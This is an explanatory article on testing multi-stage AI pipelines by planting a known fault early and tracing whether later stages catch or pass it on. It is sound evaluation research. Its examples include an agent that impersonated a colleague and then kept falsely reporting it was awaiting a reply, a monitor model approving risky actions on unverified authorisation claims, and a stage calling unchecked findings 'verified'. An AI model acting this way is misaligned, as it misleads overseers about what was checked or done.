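# Chain-level integrity testing for sequential AI pipelines

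## What is a chain-level integrity test?

A chain-level integrity test is a test of an AI system that works in several steps, each using the result of the one before. The tester plants a known fault in an early step, runs the system, and observes whether the later steps detect the fault, correct it or pass it on. The test evaluates the later steps, since the tester already knows that the early one is wrong.

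The system under test is a *pipeline*, and its steps are *stages*. A stage is usually either one call to a language model or an agent (a model that can use tools and take several actions) with its own role, such as planner or reviewer. A *handoff* is what one stage passes to the next: text, data, or a report of what the first stage did. In many pipelines, the next stage receives only the handoff.

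Handoffs consist largely of *claims*, for example that a file contains no defect or that a manager approved a payment. Every claim also has a *verification status*, which records whether anyone has checked it, who did so, and against what. A summary can easily keep the claim but drop its verification status. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how this loss affects a downstream reader. A language model acting as a safety monitor had to approve or refuse risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and each request came with a note that the action was authorised. When the note was labelled "unverified", the model Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of the actions. Without the label it approved 98%, the same rate as when the note described the authorisation as verified. The label had no effect on some models (Mistral-7B approved everything), but the models it clearly affected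 approved actions at almost the same rate whether the note had no label or described the authorisation as verified.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of computer systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An *error* is the deviation in the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of the error. Users see failures, but many errors never reach them. An error is latent until a message or signal indicates it, at which point it is detected.

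Whether a problem counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When an error reaches component A's output, A has failed, and its failure is an external fault for component B. A wrong line in a report is therefore a failure of the stage that wrote it and a fault for the stage that reads it, but still only an error for the pipeline as a whole. Avižienis and colleagues also define trust as accepted dependence, and allow that the acceptance may be "unthinking". They measure one component's trust in another by the extent to which it lacks any means of tolerating the other's failures, and a chain-level test quantifies that kind of trust.

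Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the three terms to language-model agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and discuss one run in which the failure came long after the fault. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" (the fault), sent the question to somebody else, and proceeded as if Alex had received it (the error). For 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and the run ended with no repository copied (the failure).

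### The test, step by step

The tester chooses a task with a known answer to check the final output against, and first runs the pipeline without introducing a fault. This is the *matched clean run*. The tester then introduces one *controlled fault*, such as a wrong number or a missing item, at a chosen early point, runs the same task again in the same configuration, and reads the output of every later stage.

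Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, ran a nearly minimal version of the test. Their pipeline solved arithmetic problems in four stages (extract, set up, compute, format), and each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. The fault was a false intermediate step and an answer line with a wrong value, both in the first stage's output. With Qwen3-14B in every stage, the pipeline solved 57% of 120 problems without the fault and about 21% with it.

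The same experiment shows why the clean run is necessary. With Llama-3.1-8B, the pipeline solved only about 13% of the problems with the planted fault, but it solved just 20% in the clean run, so most of the failures had nothing to do with the fault. Bu and colleagues could not distinguish the difference between the two runs from no effect.

Researchers disagree about whether to include tasks that the pipeline gets wrong even without a planted fault. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, compute their main robustness score only over tasks that the system solves when no fault is planted. *From Logs to Faults* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, plants faults only where the original run was fault-free. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, include tasks that the system already gets wrong, because they measure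 how much each agent's input and output change between the runs with and without the fault. This suits a study of how errors spread, but such tasks are of little use to a tester who wants to know how much a fault harms the user, because the pipeline already fails them without the fault.

A planted fault may also never reach its target. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that this happened in 318 of the 16,200 faulted runs scheduled for their main experiment. They excluded those runs from the analysis because a run without the fault cannot show whether the pipeline withstands it. They also passed their clean runs through the same interception code as the faulted ones, set to change nothing, so that the code itself could not explain a difference between the two. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026)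 describes a tool that records each injected fault in the execution log at the exact handoff it disturbed, such as between a planner and a coder, which makes the log easier to read later.

### An invented example: the release review

In the running example, which is invented, a company uses a four-stage pipeline to decide whether to release a new version of its shop software. Stage A reads 40 source files and lists the defects it finds, stage B checks the list, stage C summarises it, and stage D decides whether to release. The tester has prepared a version with seven defects. Only one is serious, a fault in file 23 that can pay the same refund twice, and because of it the right decision is to hold the release.

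In the clean run, A lists all seven defects and rates the double refund "blocking". B confirms the list, C reports seven defects, one of them blocking, and D holds the release.

The tester now changes one word in A's report, from "blocking" to "minor", and lets the other stages run again. B finds that each of the seven entries has a file name, a description and a severity rating, and writes that it has checked the list and confirmed seven defects. It does not open file 23. C writes, "Seven defects, all minor, all verified." D finds no blocking defect in C's summary and approves the release.

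The fault here is the changed word, the error is the wrong rating passed along in successive handoffs, and the failure is D's approval. C also reported the list's contents as verified, although B had checked only its form. C's summary is nonetheless a fair account of what C received, and C could well get full marks in a *component evaluation*, which tests one stage alone and usually on correct inputs. *Maat* (2026) builds test cases on the same pattern in other fields, such as an agent inventing a discount that later agents turn into an incorrect invoice.

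### What a run can show

*Detection* means that a later stage explicitly flags the fault. *Propagation* means that the fault, or a conclusion that depends on it, appears in a later stage's output. *Recovery* means that the final output is right despite the fault, whether or not any stage flagged it. A *false alarm* means that a later stage flags a fault in the matched clean run. These results can occur together, as some invented runs of the release review show.

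| Run | What B and C do | D's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulted | B objects that a double refund cannot be minor and restores the rating; C reports one blocking defect | Hold | Detection and recovery |
| Faulted | B confirms the list; C reports seven minor defects | Hold, because seven open defects seem too many | Propagation, then recovery without detection |
| Faulted | B marks the rating as doubtful; C leaves the remark out | Release | Detection and propagation, no recovery |
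| Faulted | B confirms the list; C reports seven minor defects | Release | Propagation, no recovery |
| Clean | B disputes a rating that is correct; C reports the dispute | Hold | False alarm |

D's decision is "hold" in three cases and "release" in two, but the decision alone doesn't show what happened earlier in the chain. In one hold the pipeline caught the fault, in another it was lucky, and in the third B disputed a correct report. The two releases also differ in what needs repair. If B raised a doubt and C dropped it, C needs fixing. If B confirmed the wrong rating, a better summary of B's report would not help.

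A pipeline can recover from an error without detecting it. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system may never need the part of its state that contains an error, or may overwrite that part before it does harm. D's complaint about the number of defects is an example of the first, because it made no use of the false rating. C might have provided an example of the second if it had been able to open the files, by rating the defects afresh and replacing "minor" with "blocking" without comment. The user benefits equally in both cases, but they are very different evidence about the pipeline. D's objection would not protect the next release if it had only four defects. C's silent correction would be a real strength, though it would leave A's fault unreported and so unrepaired. Avižienis and colleagues give a similar warning about fault masking in conventional systems, where routine compensation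 can hide a growing loss of the redundancy it relies on.

Zhou and colleagues observed such cases in their experiments. About 10% of the runs in which the fault had a recorded effect on downstream work (1,457 runs) still succeeded. They also describe the reverse, a run that failed even though its final answer matched the expected one word for word. A message from a worker agent to a verifier had lost three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. A test that compared only answers would have passed this run, but they counted it as a failure because the task required an answer supported by evidence.

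To distinguish robustness from a lucky retry, Jia and colleagues separately measure how often the system notices something wrong and responds, how often that response fixes the planted fault, and how often the task then succeeds. Separating these measures helps because a system can repair the immediate fault and still fail the task due to its after-effects. Yu and colleagues make the more general point that quite different patterns of adopting and correcting an error can produce the same correctness score.

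The false-alarm count is needed to interpret the detection count. If B objected to every list it received, it would detect every planted fault, and only its false alarms on clean runs would show that its objections carried no information.

### Origins, and the lack of a settled name

Engineers have long tested systems by deliberately introducing faults. According to Zhou and colleagues, early fault injection imitated hardware faults by altering the state of processors and memory. Later tools dropped, delayed or corrupted the messages between services in distributed software. Netflix's Simian Army caused failures in the company's running systems to test whether they held up, and it gave rise to chaos engineering. A more selective method, lineage-driven fault injection, breaks the dependencies whose loss is most likely to invalidate a result. Work on language models draws on both methods. *Idempotency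 Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of agents' tool actions, cites the 2015 paper on lineage-driven fault injection and the 2016 article "Chaos engineering".

Mutation testing applies the idea to a program's tests. The programmer makes one small change to working code, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, and runs the test suite. If every test still passes, the tests have missed a known bug. A chain-level test is more like mutation testing than like switching off a server, because the fault is planted to test the checkers. Jia and colleagues, who rewrite agents' messages in transit, call some of their rewrites mutations.

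Testing language models requires a different kind of planted fault, one that is wrong in meaning but flawless in form. Conventional software tends to crash or time out when it meets a fault, and monitoring programs detect this. Jia and colleagues point out that agents given a false fact or a distorted instruction often carry on without any technical exception. Some recent work is closer to conventional software testing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), presented as the first systematic application of chaos engineering to evaluating language-model agents, disrupts the tools that an agent calls. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does the same; MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Both test whether an agent copes with a broken tool, which is related to but different from testing whether one stage catches another's mistake.

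The field has no settled name, and "chain-level integrity test" is only a description. Jia and colleagues write about fault injection, and Zhou and colleagues write about communication faults. Yu and colleagues and *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) study error propagation, while *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) has a chapter on fault-injection recovery testing. The studies also use "recovery" differently. For Bu and colleagues, a pipeline recovers when its final answers are right again. Jia and colleagues also use the term "local recovery" for repairing the immediate fault, which can succeed even if the run ends in failure. Two published recovery rates may therefore measure different things.

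## Why can every stage pass its own evaluation while the chain fails?

A stage in a pipeline has to produce the right output when its input is right and flag a fault when its input contains one. Component evaluation usually measures only the first ability, because testers write correct inputs. Suppose the company in the release review tests stage B on a hundred accurate defect lists, and B rightly confirms all of them. B scores 100%, but so would a version of B that confirmed every list without reading it and would therefore never catch a wrong rating.

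### A four-stage calculation

Take a pipeline of four stages, each of which is right on 95% of correct inputs. Stage one then introduces a fault in 5% of runs, and the fault reaches the end if all three later stages miss it. If each later stage catches an inherited fault with probability $d$, independently of the others, the share of all runs in which a stage-one fault reaches the end is

$$0.05 \times (1-d)^3.$$

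This comes to about 4.3% of runs when $d$ is 5% and 0.04%, roughly a hundred times less, when $d$ is 80%. Every stage scores 95% in both pipelines, so evaluating each stage on correct inputs cannot reveal the difference.

The independence assumption often fails. If the three later stages all miss the same faults, the second and third checks add nothing. If each catches 80% of faults, the fault then gets through in 1% of runs instead of 0.04%. With weak checks the assumption hardly matters (4.75% instead of 4.3%), so the calculation is most misleading for the pipelines that look safest. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found that when two copies of one model worked in sequence, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

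The calculation also assumes that every caught fault is repaired. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that revise answers after debating copies of themselves or reviewing their own work. It counted any changed answer as a detection, a looser standard than an explicit flag. On hard maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off changed its answer in only 1.3% of the steps between debate rounds, although about a fifth of its first answers were wrong. When it changed an answer, the new one was wrong 64% of the time. Across the 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method in the main analysis, 53% to 94% of revised answers were wrong. If half the corrections in the 80% pipeline were wrong, each stage would repair only 40% of inherited faults, and a wrong result would reach the end in about 1.1% of runs.

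### What changes when a stage joins a chain

Engineers normally test the parts of a system before the assembly, and they treat the parts' results as evidence that the assembly will work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and argues that agents undermine this inference. In conventional software, designers fix the interface between two components in advance, so a tester can test against it. Between two agents, the interface is whatever the upstream agent writes, so the downstream agent no longer receives the inputs it was tested on.

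A stage's failure rate can therefore depend heavily on the stage that feeds it. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' main cross-vendor experiment, the upstream agent failed on 38% of tasks and the downstream agent on 37%. When they put a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, upstream, the upstream failure rate was under 2% and the downstream rate was 6%. They attribute the downstream drop to cleaner input. The two task sets were different but came from the same generator.

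A chain can also fail even when every stage follows its instructions. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted no faults in their four-stage maths pipeline. The first stage had to list the numerical quantities in a problem and the question to answer. When each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, Gemma 3 12B solved 15% of 200 problems. It solved 55.5% when the later stages also saw the original problem, and 79.5% when it answered in a single call.

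A list of quantities can be complete and still omit how the quantities are related. In a three-stage version, Bu and colleagues told the list-writing stage to include "every relationship stated between them", and the loss from hiding the problem fell from 36.5 points to 7. The earlier list would have passed a component test that compared it with the original instruction, because the fault was in the instruction.

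### What an ordinary end-to-end test leaves out

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole pipeline by assembling all the agents in the configuration planned for deployment and letting them interact in a sandbox over many rounds. Such a test would have exposed the loss in the maths pipeline. But unless the tester plants a fault, the test can't show whether later stages catch inherited faults until an early stage happens to make a mistake.

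First-stage errors may be rare. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) measured how often a planner, the first stage, introduced an error, and found rates from under 1% for Gemini on one task to about 40% for GPT-4o on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. Both models are now old, but the spread matters more here than the exact rates. At 1%, a test of 200 ordinary tasks contains about two first-stage errors, too few to distinguish a pipeline that catches 5% of them at each stage from one that catches 80%. If the tester plants an error in all 200 runs, about 171 errors reach the end in the weaker pipeline and about two in the stronger.

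Natural faults are also spread unevenly across the stages. In the document-retrieval pipelines tested in *From Logs to Faults*, the embedder, which turns text into numbers for searching, rarely failed. Partly for this reason, the researchers planted faults and built a test set with 30 runs for each of 16 combinations of pipeline and stage.

Even when faults are common enough to detect, it is hard to tell their cause from the final score. We can extend the four-stage example to count faults from every stage, still treating each catch as a repair. The final answer is then right in about 83% of runs when the stages catch 5% of inherited faults, and in about 94% when they catch 80%. An end-to-end test could detect that difference. But a pipeline that catches 80% would also score 83% if its last stage were right on only 83% of correct inputs, so the same score could call for either better checking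 or a better last stage. Smaller differences may not be detectable at all. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

A pipeline's final result may not show which stage failed. In a small experiment, *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) gave a three-stage pipeline 60 cases based on consumer complaints, with the evidence intact, over-compressed, partly missing or contradictory. One stage made a decision, another audited it, and a third handled escalation. Among outputs in the required format, the audit stage flagged the damaged evidence every time, and the escalation stage never recovered from it. The end result would have been the same if the audit stage had missed the damage. The share of correctly formatted outputs also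 tended to rise when the evidence got worse, so a team that monitored only the format would have seen an apparent improvement. Rahman used one model, GLM-5.2, in one run and took the detection and recovery labels from the model's own output, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

Testers can get around the rarity of faults by planting them, even if they still read only the final answer. *Sherlock* (2025) plants faults at one step of a workflow at a time, reruns everything downstream and records how much the final accuracy drops. It does this to decide where to add a verifier, and the average drop may be enough for that purpose. The average would not show whether a later stage missed the fault or flagged it to no effect.

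### Can component tests predict the chain?

Component tests don't have to use correct inputs. If testers measured how each stage responds to faulty input, they might be able to predict how the chain will behave by combining the results, much as the calculation above combined catch rates. This is the best argument against testing whole chains, and Yu and colleagues have the best evidence for it, from a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

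Each question has two matched runs, one clean and one with an error written into the material, such as a changed date or name. The error goes either to every agent that reads the shared input or to one agent only. A separate model, the observer, compares what each agent received in the two runs, then what each agent wrote. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 on four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task.

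From these scores Yu and colleagues fit two models for each agent. The input-assembly model estimates how a change in the source material or in upstream messages alters what the agent receives. The agent-response model estimates how much of that alteration appears in what the agent writes. Without this separation, an agent that received a lot of error would look the same as one that handled a little error badly. To predict a whole run, they work through the agents in order and feed each prediction into the next:

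$$\hat{x}^{\text{in}}_v = A_v \hat{f}_v, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{out}}_v = M_v \hat{x}^{\text{in}}_v.$$

Here $\hat{f}_v$ contains the changes in everything that feeds agent $v$, $A_v$ is the input-assembly model, and $M_v$ is the agent-response model. The hats mark predictions. $A_v$ and $M_v$ are matrices because one kind of error can turn into another. With only one kind of error and one source, they would be single numbers. For example, if an agent's input reflected 90% of an upstream change and its output kept half of that, the agent would pass on 45%, and two such agents in a row would pass on about 20%.

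Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions from HotpotQA, where answers require facts from several documents. They used three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents, only one of which was a plain sequence. REPA ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the final output would change, and its ranking had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, where 1 is perfect agreement. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial error without using the agents in between, reached 0.47. Local measurements therefore carry information about the chain. REPA's advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the changes, with a mean absolute error of 0.22 to 0.24 depending on the model, against 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression.

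The same pattern appears in ErrPropBench-10, their benchmark of 1,500 questions, which covers three sets of multi-document questions and seven subjects, including DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. The rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. For photosynthesis, REPA got the order mostly right (a rank correlation of 0.82) but was off by 0.39 on average.

All of this depends on the observer's scores, which Yu and colleagues checked on 200 pairs of HotpotQA outputs against two reference graders, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The observer, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, agreed well with the reference on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is exact agreement) and less well on hallucination (0.60). The reference graders were themselves less consistent about faithfulness to the source. A more serious problem is that the check used a newer scoring procedure than the predictions did. In the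 older procedure, the observer received a note about the planted error and an instruction to ignore it, and Yu and colleagues say their check does not validate those earlier scores. The 0.84 figure therefore comes from measurements that were not fully blind. The advantage over direct regression is somewhat more reliable, since both methods used the same scores for the initial error and the final change, although only REPA also used the scores in between.

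REPA also differs slightly from component testing. Yu and colleagues measured each agent while it worked inside the pipeline, on messages written by its neighbours, and fitted the models separately for each workflow. It is still unknown whether measurements of agents on their own would combine as well, or whether the results would hold for other model families and for pipelines that change their structure as they run. REPA also predicts a change in content, not the chance of a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did.

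They also used REPA to decide which agent should receive retrieved documents. On questions without planted errors, giving the documents to one agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Giving them to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one, and was clearly more accurate on only one of the three models. The saving is useful, but the experiment did not test a randomly chosen agent, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from REPA's choice. In a separate repair experiment that did include random choices, Yu and colleagues disabled agents in six workflows, which cut accuracy from 0.32 to 0.17, and then used each method to choose one agent to restore. REPA's choices brought accuracy back to about 0.31, closer to the original than random choices did.

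Component results can also be used to estimate how often a system fails when its agents work side by side. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the same page of chemical hazard data and vote. From each model's separate results, they calculated that the vote would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests; the observed votes implied 1.2% to 5.0%. They call this a consistency check, not a prediction, because both ranges come from the same runs on nine substances. Every model also read a correct saved page, so the comparison did not test errors from upstream. These errors matter in a sequential pipeline, and the paper points out that copying the last agent cannot remove an error that all the copies receive.

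### Choosing a test

| | Component evaluation | Ordinary end-to-end test | Chain-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Usually correct input for one stage | A realistic task for the whole pipeline | The same task with and without a controlled fault |
| What the tester reads | That stage's output | The final output | The output of every later stage |
| Question | Can this stage do its own job? | How often does the pipeline succeed in ordinary work? | What happens to this fault once it is in the pipeline? |
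| What stays hidden | The response to faulty input | Which stage caused or missed a fault | How often such a fault arises |

A team choosing between two models for stage A of the release review can start with a component evaluation, but a team that wants to know whether the whole review beats a single model call needs an end-to-end test. To estimate how often a wrong rating from A will lead to a bad release, a team can multiply how often A gets a rating wrong by how often a wrong rating survives B, C and D. It can measure the first rate by checking A's output against known answers in ordinary runs, and the second with a chain-level test. In the four-stage example, the rates were 5% and 86%, so a wrong rating reached the end 4.3% of the time.

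Testing a component with faulty inputs is a quick step between ordinary component tests and a run of the whole chain. If the company rewrites B's instructions, it can first give B a hundred lists that each contain a wrong rating. If B confirms them all, the company can postpone running the whole chain. If B flags most of them, the company still has to run the chain, because C may drop B's warning.

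## How is a controlled fault put into an early stage?

In the release review, stage A opens the source files with a tool, writes a report and passes it to stage B. A tester can plant a fault in A's instructions, in the results that A's tool returns, in A's finished report, or in the copy of the report sent to B. The location determines which stages the run tests and what else changes with the fault.

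### Where the fault enters

Changing the instructions is the least precise method. If the tester tells A to play down payment defects, A writes the fault in its own words, so the result looks like any other report from A. But A may not follow the instruction. If it does, it may also soften other ratings, leave out details or change its tone, so if D approves the release, the tester can't tell which change caused the approval. The fault also varies from run to run because A writes a new report each time.

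A changed tool result gives A a chance to catch the fault. Suppose the tool returns an old copy of file 23, from before the double refund appeared. If A notices the date and asks for the current file, no fault enters the chain, and the tester learns nothing about B, C and D from that run. The tester must also decide which other stages get the old copy. If only A's result is wrong and B can open files, B can find the defect by opening file 23. If the tester replaces the file itself, B sees the same old copy as A.

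The tester can edit A's finished report, which removes A from the test and gives the tester control over the exact words. Bu and colleagues did this in their arithmetic pipeline. The fault is certain to be in the handoff, but it may contradict the text around it. For example, if the tester changes "blocking" to "minor" but the report still describes a defect that pays customers twice, B could catch the fault from that contradiction alone.

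The tester can also intercept A's report and change only the copy B receives. If only that copy travels down the chain, the effect is the same as editing the report. But if the pipeline keeps A's original in a shared store, C or D may read the word "blocking" there. Interception also allows faults unrelated to wording, such as losing a message or sending it to the wrong stage.

*From Logs to Faults* describes a way to intercept messages without changing the pipeline's code. The researchers took five open-source document-retrieval pipelines and routed their calls to outside services through a proxy, a program that relays traffic. The proxy identified which stage had made each call, changed the request or the response, and sent it on, so every later stage reacted as it would to a real fault. The researchers could not plant search faults in three of the pipelines because their document searches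 did not go through the proxy.

### What the fault contains

The tester must also choose the content of the fault. The table gives one example of each main kind, and each example is a change to A's report in the release review.

| Kind of fault | Original report | Report with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Double refund in file 23: blocking | Double refund in file 23: minor |
| Fabricated source | No mitigating rule cited | "Payment policy 12 reverses duplicate refunds" (there is no such policy) |
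| Missing item | Seven defects | Six defects, without the double refund |
| Stale data | Findings from the new version of file 23 | Findings from the previous version, which had no such defect |
| Lost qualification | "The bank might reject the second refund" | "The bank will reject the second refund" |
| False report of checking | "I did not run the refund tests" | "I ran the refund tests, and they passed" |

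The tester then has to decide how much of the rest of the report to change to match. If the tester removes the double refund from the list but leaves the heading as "seven defects", B can catch the fault by counting. If the tester also changes the heading to six, B has to look at the files. Both are reasonable tests, but they test different abilities, so a detection rate means little without a record of which one the tester ran.

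Experiments have covered these kinds unevenly. Wrong values, such as an altered figure in a financial report, are easy to plant and score. Lost qualifications get much less attention. In the final test set of *From Logs to Faults*, 43 runs had a wrong year added to the question, while only one had a date or qualifier removed. Jia and colleagues remove words such as "likely", but they count this as a form of hallucination, along with false facts and invented reasoning steps, so their results can't show how often a system notices a missing "likely".

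### Fifteen faults in three systems

In *MAS-FIRE* (February 2026), Jia and colleagues planted 15 types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs, or rerouting messages without altering their content.

| Area | Fault types | How they planted them |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Inexecutable plan; critical information loss | A model rewrote the plan |
| Memory | Memory loss; context length violation | A program cut or compressed the conversation history |
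| Reasoning | Hallucination | A model rewrote the reasoning |
| Action | Tool selection error; parameter filling error; parameter format error | A model changed the tool or its inputs; a program broke the format |
| Configuration | Role ambiguity; blind trust | They changed an agent's standing instructions |
| Instruction | Logic conflict; ambiguity | A model rewrote the user's request |
| Communication | Message cycle; message storm; broadcast amplification | A program returned, repeated or misdirected messages |

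The experiments covered three systems. MetaGPT writes code through a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends doubtful answers back for revision. In Camel, one agent instructs another, which in these experiments shopped on a simulated website. Each system ran once per task with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and once with DeepSeek-V3, first released in December 2024. Both models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Without faults, MetaGPT solved 99% of 164 programming tasks with GPT-5 and 89% with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic correctly answered 87% of 400 questions with GPT-5 and 78% with DeepSeek-V3, and Camel succeeded at 38% and 33% of 251 shopping tasks, respectively. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, wrote the faults that required understanding the text.

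The robustness score is the share of tasks the system solved in the clean run that it still solved with the fault. MetaGPT, the linear workflow, mostly scored far below Table-Critic, which has a closed loop.

| Fault | MetaGPT (linear) | Table-Critic (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning faults | As low as 44% | Over 89% |
| Role ambiguity | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| Conflicting or ambiguous request | At most 14% | 17% to 41% |
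| Blind trust | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Jia and colleagues put the advantage of a review loop at about 45 points for planning faults. They explain that MetaGPT passes a bad plan to every later role, while Table-Critic can reject it and try again. But the 45 points come from MetaGPT's result with the weaker model; with GPT-5, it scored 56% on inexecutable plans, which narrows the gap to about 33 points. The two systems also did different work, and a bad plan may do more damage to a program than to a table lookup. The result is a good reason to try a review loop, but a team would have to add one to its own pipeline and repeat the same tasks to find out how much it helps.

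Besides a loop, a shared message pool and message filtering can also protect a pipeline. When information went missing, MetaGPT scored over 90% and Camel about 67%. MetaGPT's later roles could look up the lost details in a shared pool of messages, which Camel lacked. MetaGPT also scored over 93% on the communication faults, because ordinary code filtered out repeated and misdirected messages before they reached any agent. The other two systems had no message component in which to plant these faults.

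The low scores for altered requests should be interpreted more cautiously. One example turns "Sort by revenue descending" into "Organize the data appropriately". A system that receives only the second version can't recover the sort key or order from it, so a failure may reflect the missing instructions rather than a weakness in the later stages.

### When a stronger model does worse

*MAS-FIRE* tested blind trust in Table-Critic by instructing the judge to trust the answering agent without verification, then planting errors in that agent's reasoning. The robustness score was 6% with GPT-5 and 71% with DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 following the bad instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often questioned the reasoning anyway.

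The stronger model, GPT-5, did better than DeepSeek-V3 when the injector planted hallucinations in MetaGPT and left the instructions alone, scoring 45% to DeepSeek-V3's 23%. Its greater ability helped with a false claim, but its greater obedience hurt when it was instructed to stop checking. It's debatable whether to call this obedience a lack of robustness, since the judge did exactly what its instructions required.

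The test also made two changes at once, to the judge's instructions and to the reasoning it had to judge. To separate their effects, a tester would also need runs with only the planted errors and runs with only the new instruction. The evidence for the explanation is also weaker than it appears. Jia and colleagues report that GPT-5's judge accepted the bad reasoning in about 93.68% of its failed cases. That equals the share of all tasks that failed (100% minus 6.32%), so the figure may just be the failure rate.

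A chain-level test should leave the checkers' instructions unchanged. To find out whether B catches a wrong rating, a tester should change A's report and nothing in B. Telling B to trust A is a separate experiment, which is useful if the company's real prompts contain such an instruction.

### Faults in tool results

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) plants faults in the results an agent gets from its tools. It first runs the agent with working tools and saves every response. It then runs the same task again, returning the saved responses but changing exactly one. If the agent reacts by making a new call, *AgentCheck* sends that call to the real tool. Before the changed response, the two runs differ only because of randomness in the model.

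Mazumder and Lia used 12 types of fault in three groups of four. Tools can break, for example by timing out or refusing permission. They can return bad data that is stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. Or they can deliver malicious content, such as hidden instructions. Mazumder and Lia ran 120 scenarios, ten for each type, on five agent set-ups. Two used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the others used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only 2026 model. The DeepSeek set-up passed the most scenarios (105) and the Llama set-up passed the fewest (77). On average, the set-ups passed 92% each of the broken-tool and malicious-content scenarios, but just under half of those with bad data.

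In one bad-data scenario, the user asks for India's current population. The fault replaces a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, and the agent can see the year. Three of the five set-ups presented the census figure as current. Unlike a timeout, which produces an error, stale data looks like a normal answer. But Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, and they advise treating the pattern as a hypothesis.

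Because the program can repeat a fault exactly, it can also test a repair. After Mazumder and Lia added an automatic retry to the Llama set-up, the set-up passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three. The retry did not help with stale data, where the set-up passed three scenarios instead of four, because old data triggers no error and so no retry.

These runs test one agent, so they measure whether a fault gets into a chain but not what happens to it afterwards. A tester could extend the method to the release review by giving A stale file contents and reading every later output. But B, C and D would face only the faults that A missed, which are probably subtler than the ones A caught.

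### Faults written by a model

*AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write faults that suited each task, such as an infinite loop in a program or a plausible miscalculation in a maths problem. The goal was to create a large set of labelled failures for training other models to identify which agent had gone wrong, and how. The researchers began with successful runs by agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The fault-writing model then altered an agent's input or replaced its output, working from a list of 14 error types that includes withholding information and skipping verification.

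Kong and colleagues kept a run only if the task then failed, which left 9,533 runs from six agent systems and six sets of tasks. Training on these runs raised one 14-billion-parameter model's average score for identifying the faulty agents and their errors from 14 to 27 out of 100.

The same filter makes the data useless for measuring recovery. Suppose a tester plants 100 faults and the later stages correct 70 of them. The filter keeps only the 30 uncorrected faults, so the measured recovery rate is zero however well the pipeline recovers. The remaining faults are also the ones the pipeline handles worst, so the data would misrepresent which kinds are common or easy to catch. *From Logs to Faults* has a milder version of the problem because it excluded some fault types from its test set after finding that they rarely affected the answer.

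Keeping only failed runs can also let in wrong labels. Kong and colleagues label each run with the fault they meant to plant. If an agent ignored its altered input and the task failed for another reason, the label would identify the wrong agent. To guard against this, they start from successful runs and make the agents as predictable as possible, but the failure alone doesn't prove that the planted fault caused it.

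Faults written by one model may also share a recognisable style. When Kong and colleagues trained a model on synthetic runs, its scores on synthetic runs kept rising, but its scores on a separate set of failures labelled by people peaked after two passes through the training data. They suggest that the model had started to learn the style of the synthetic runs. A later stage in a pipeline might likewise react to a sentence's odd wording and get credit for catching a false claim. The tester can control for this by having the model that wrote the fault also reword A's report in the clean run without changing its meaning.

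### Is the fault the only difference?

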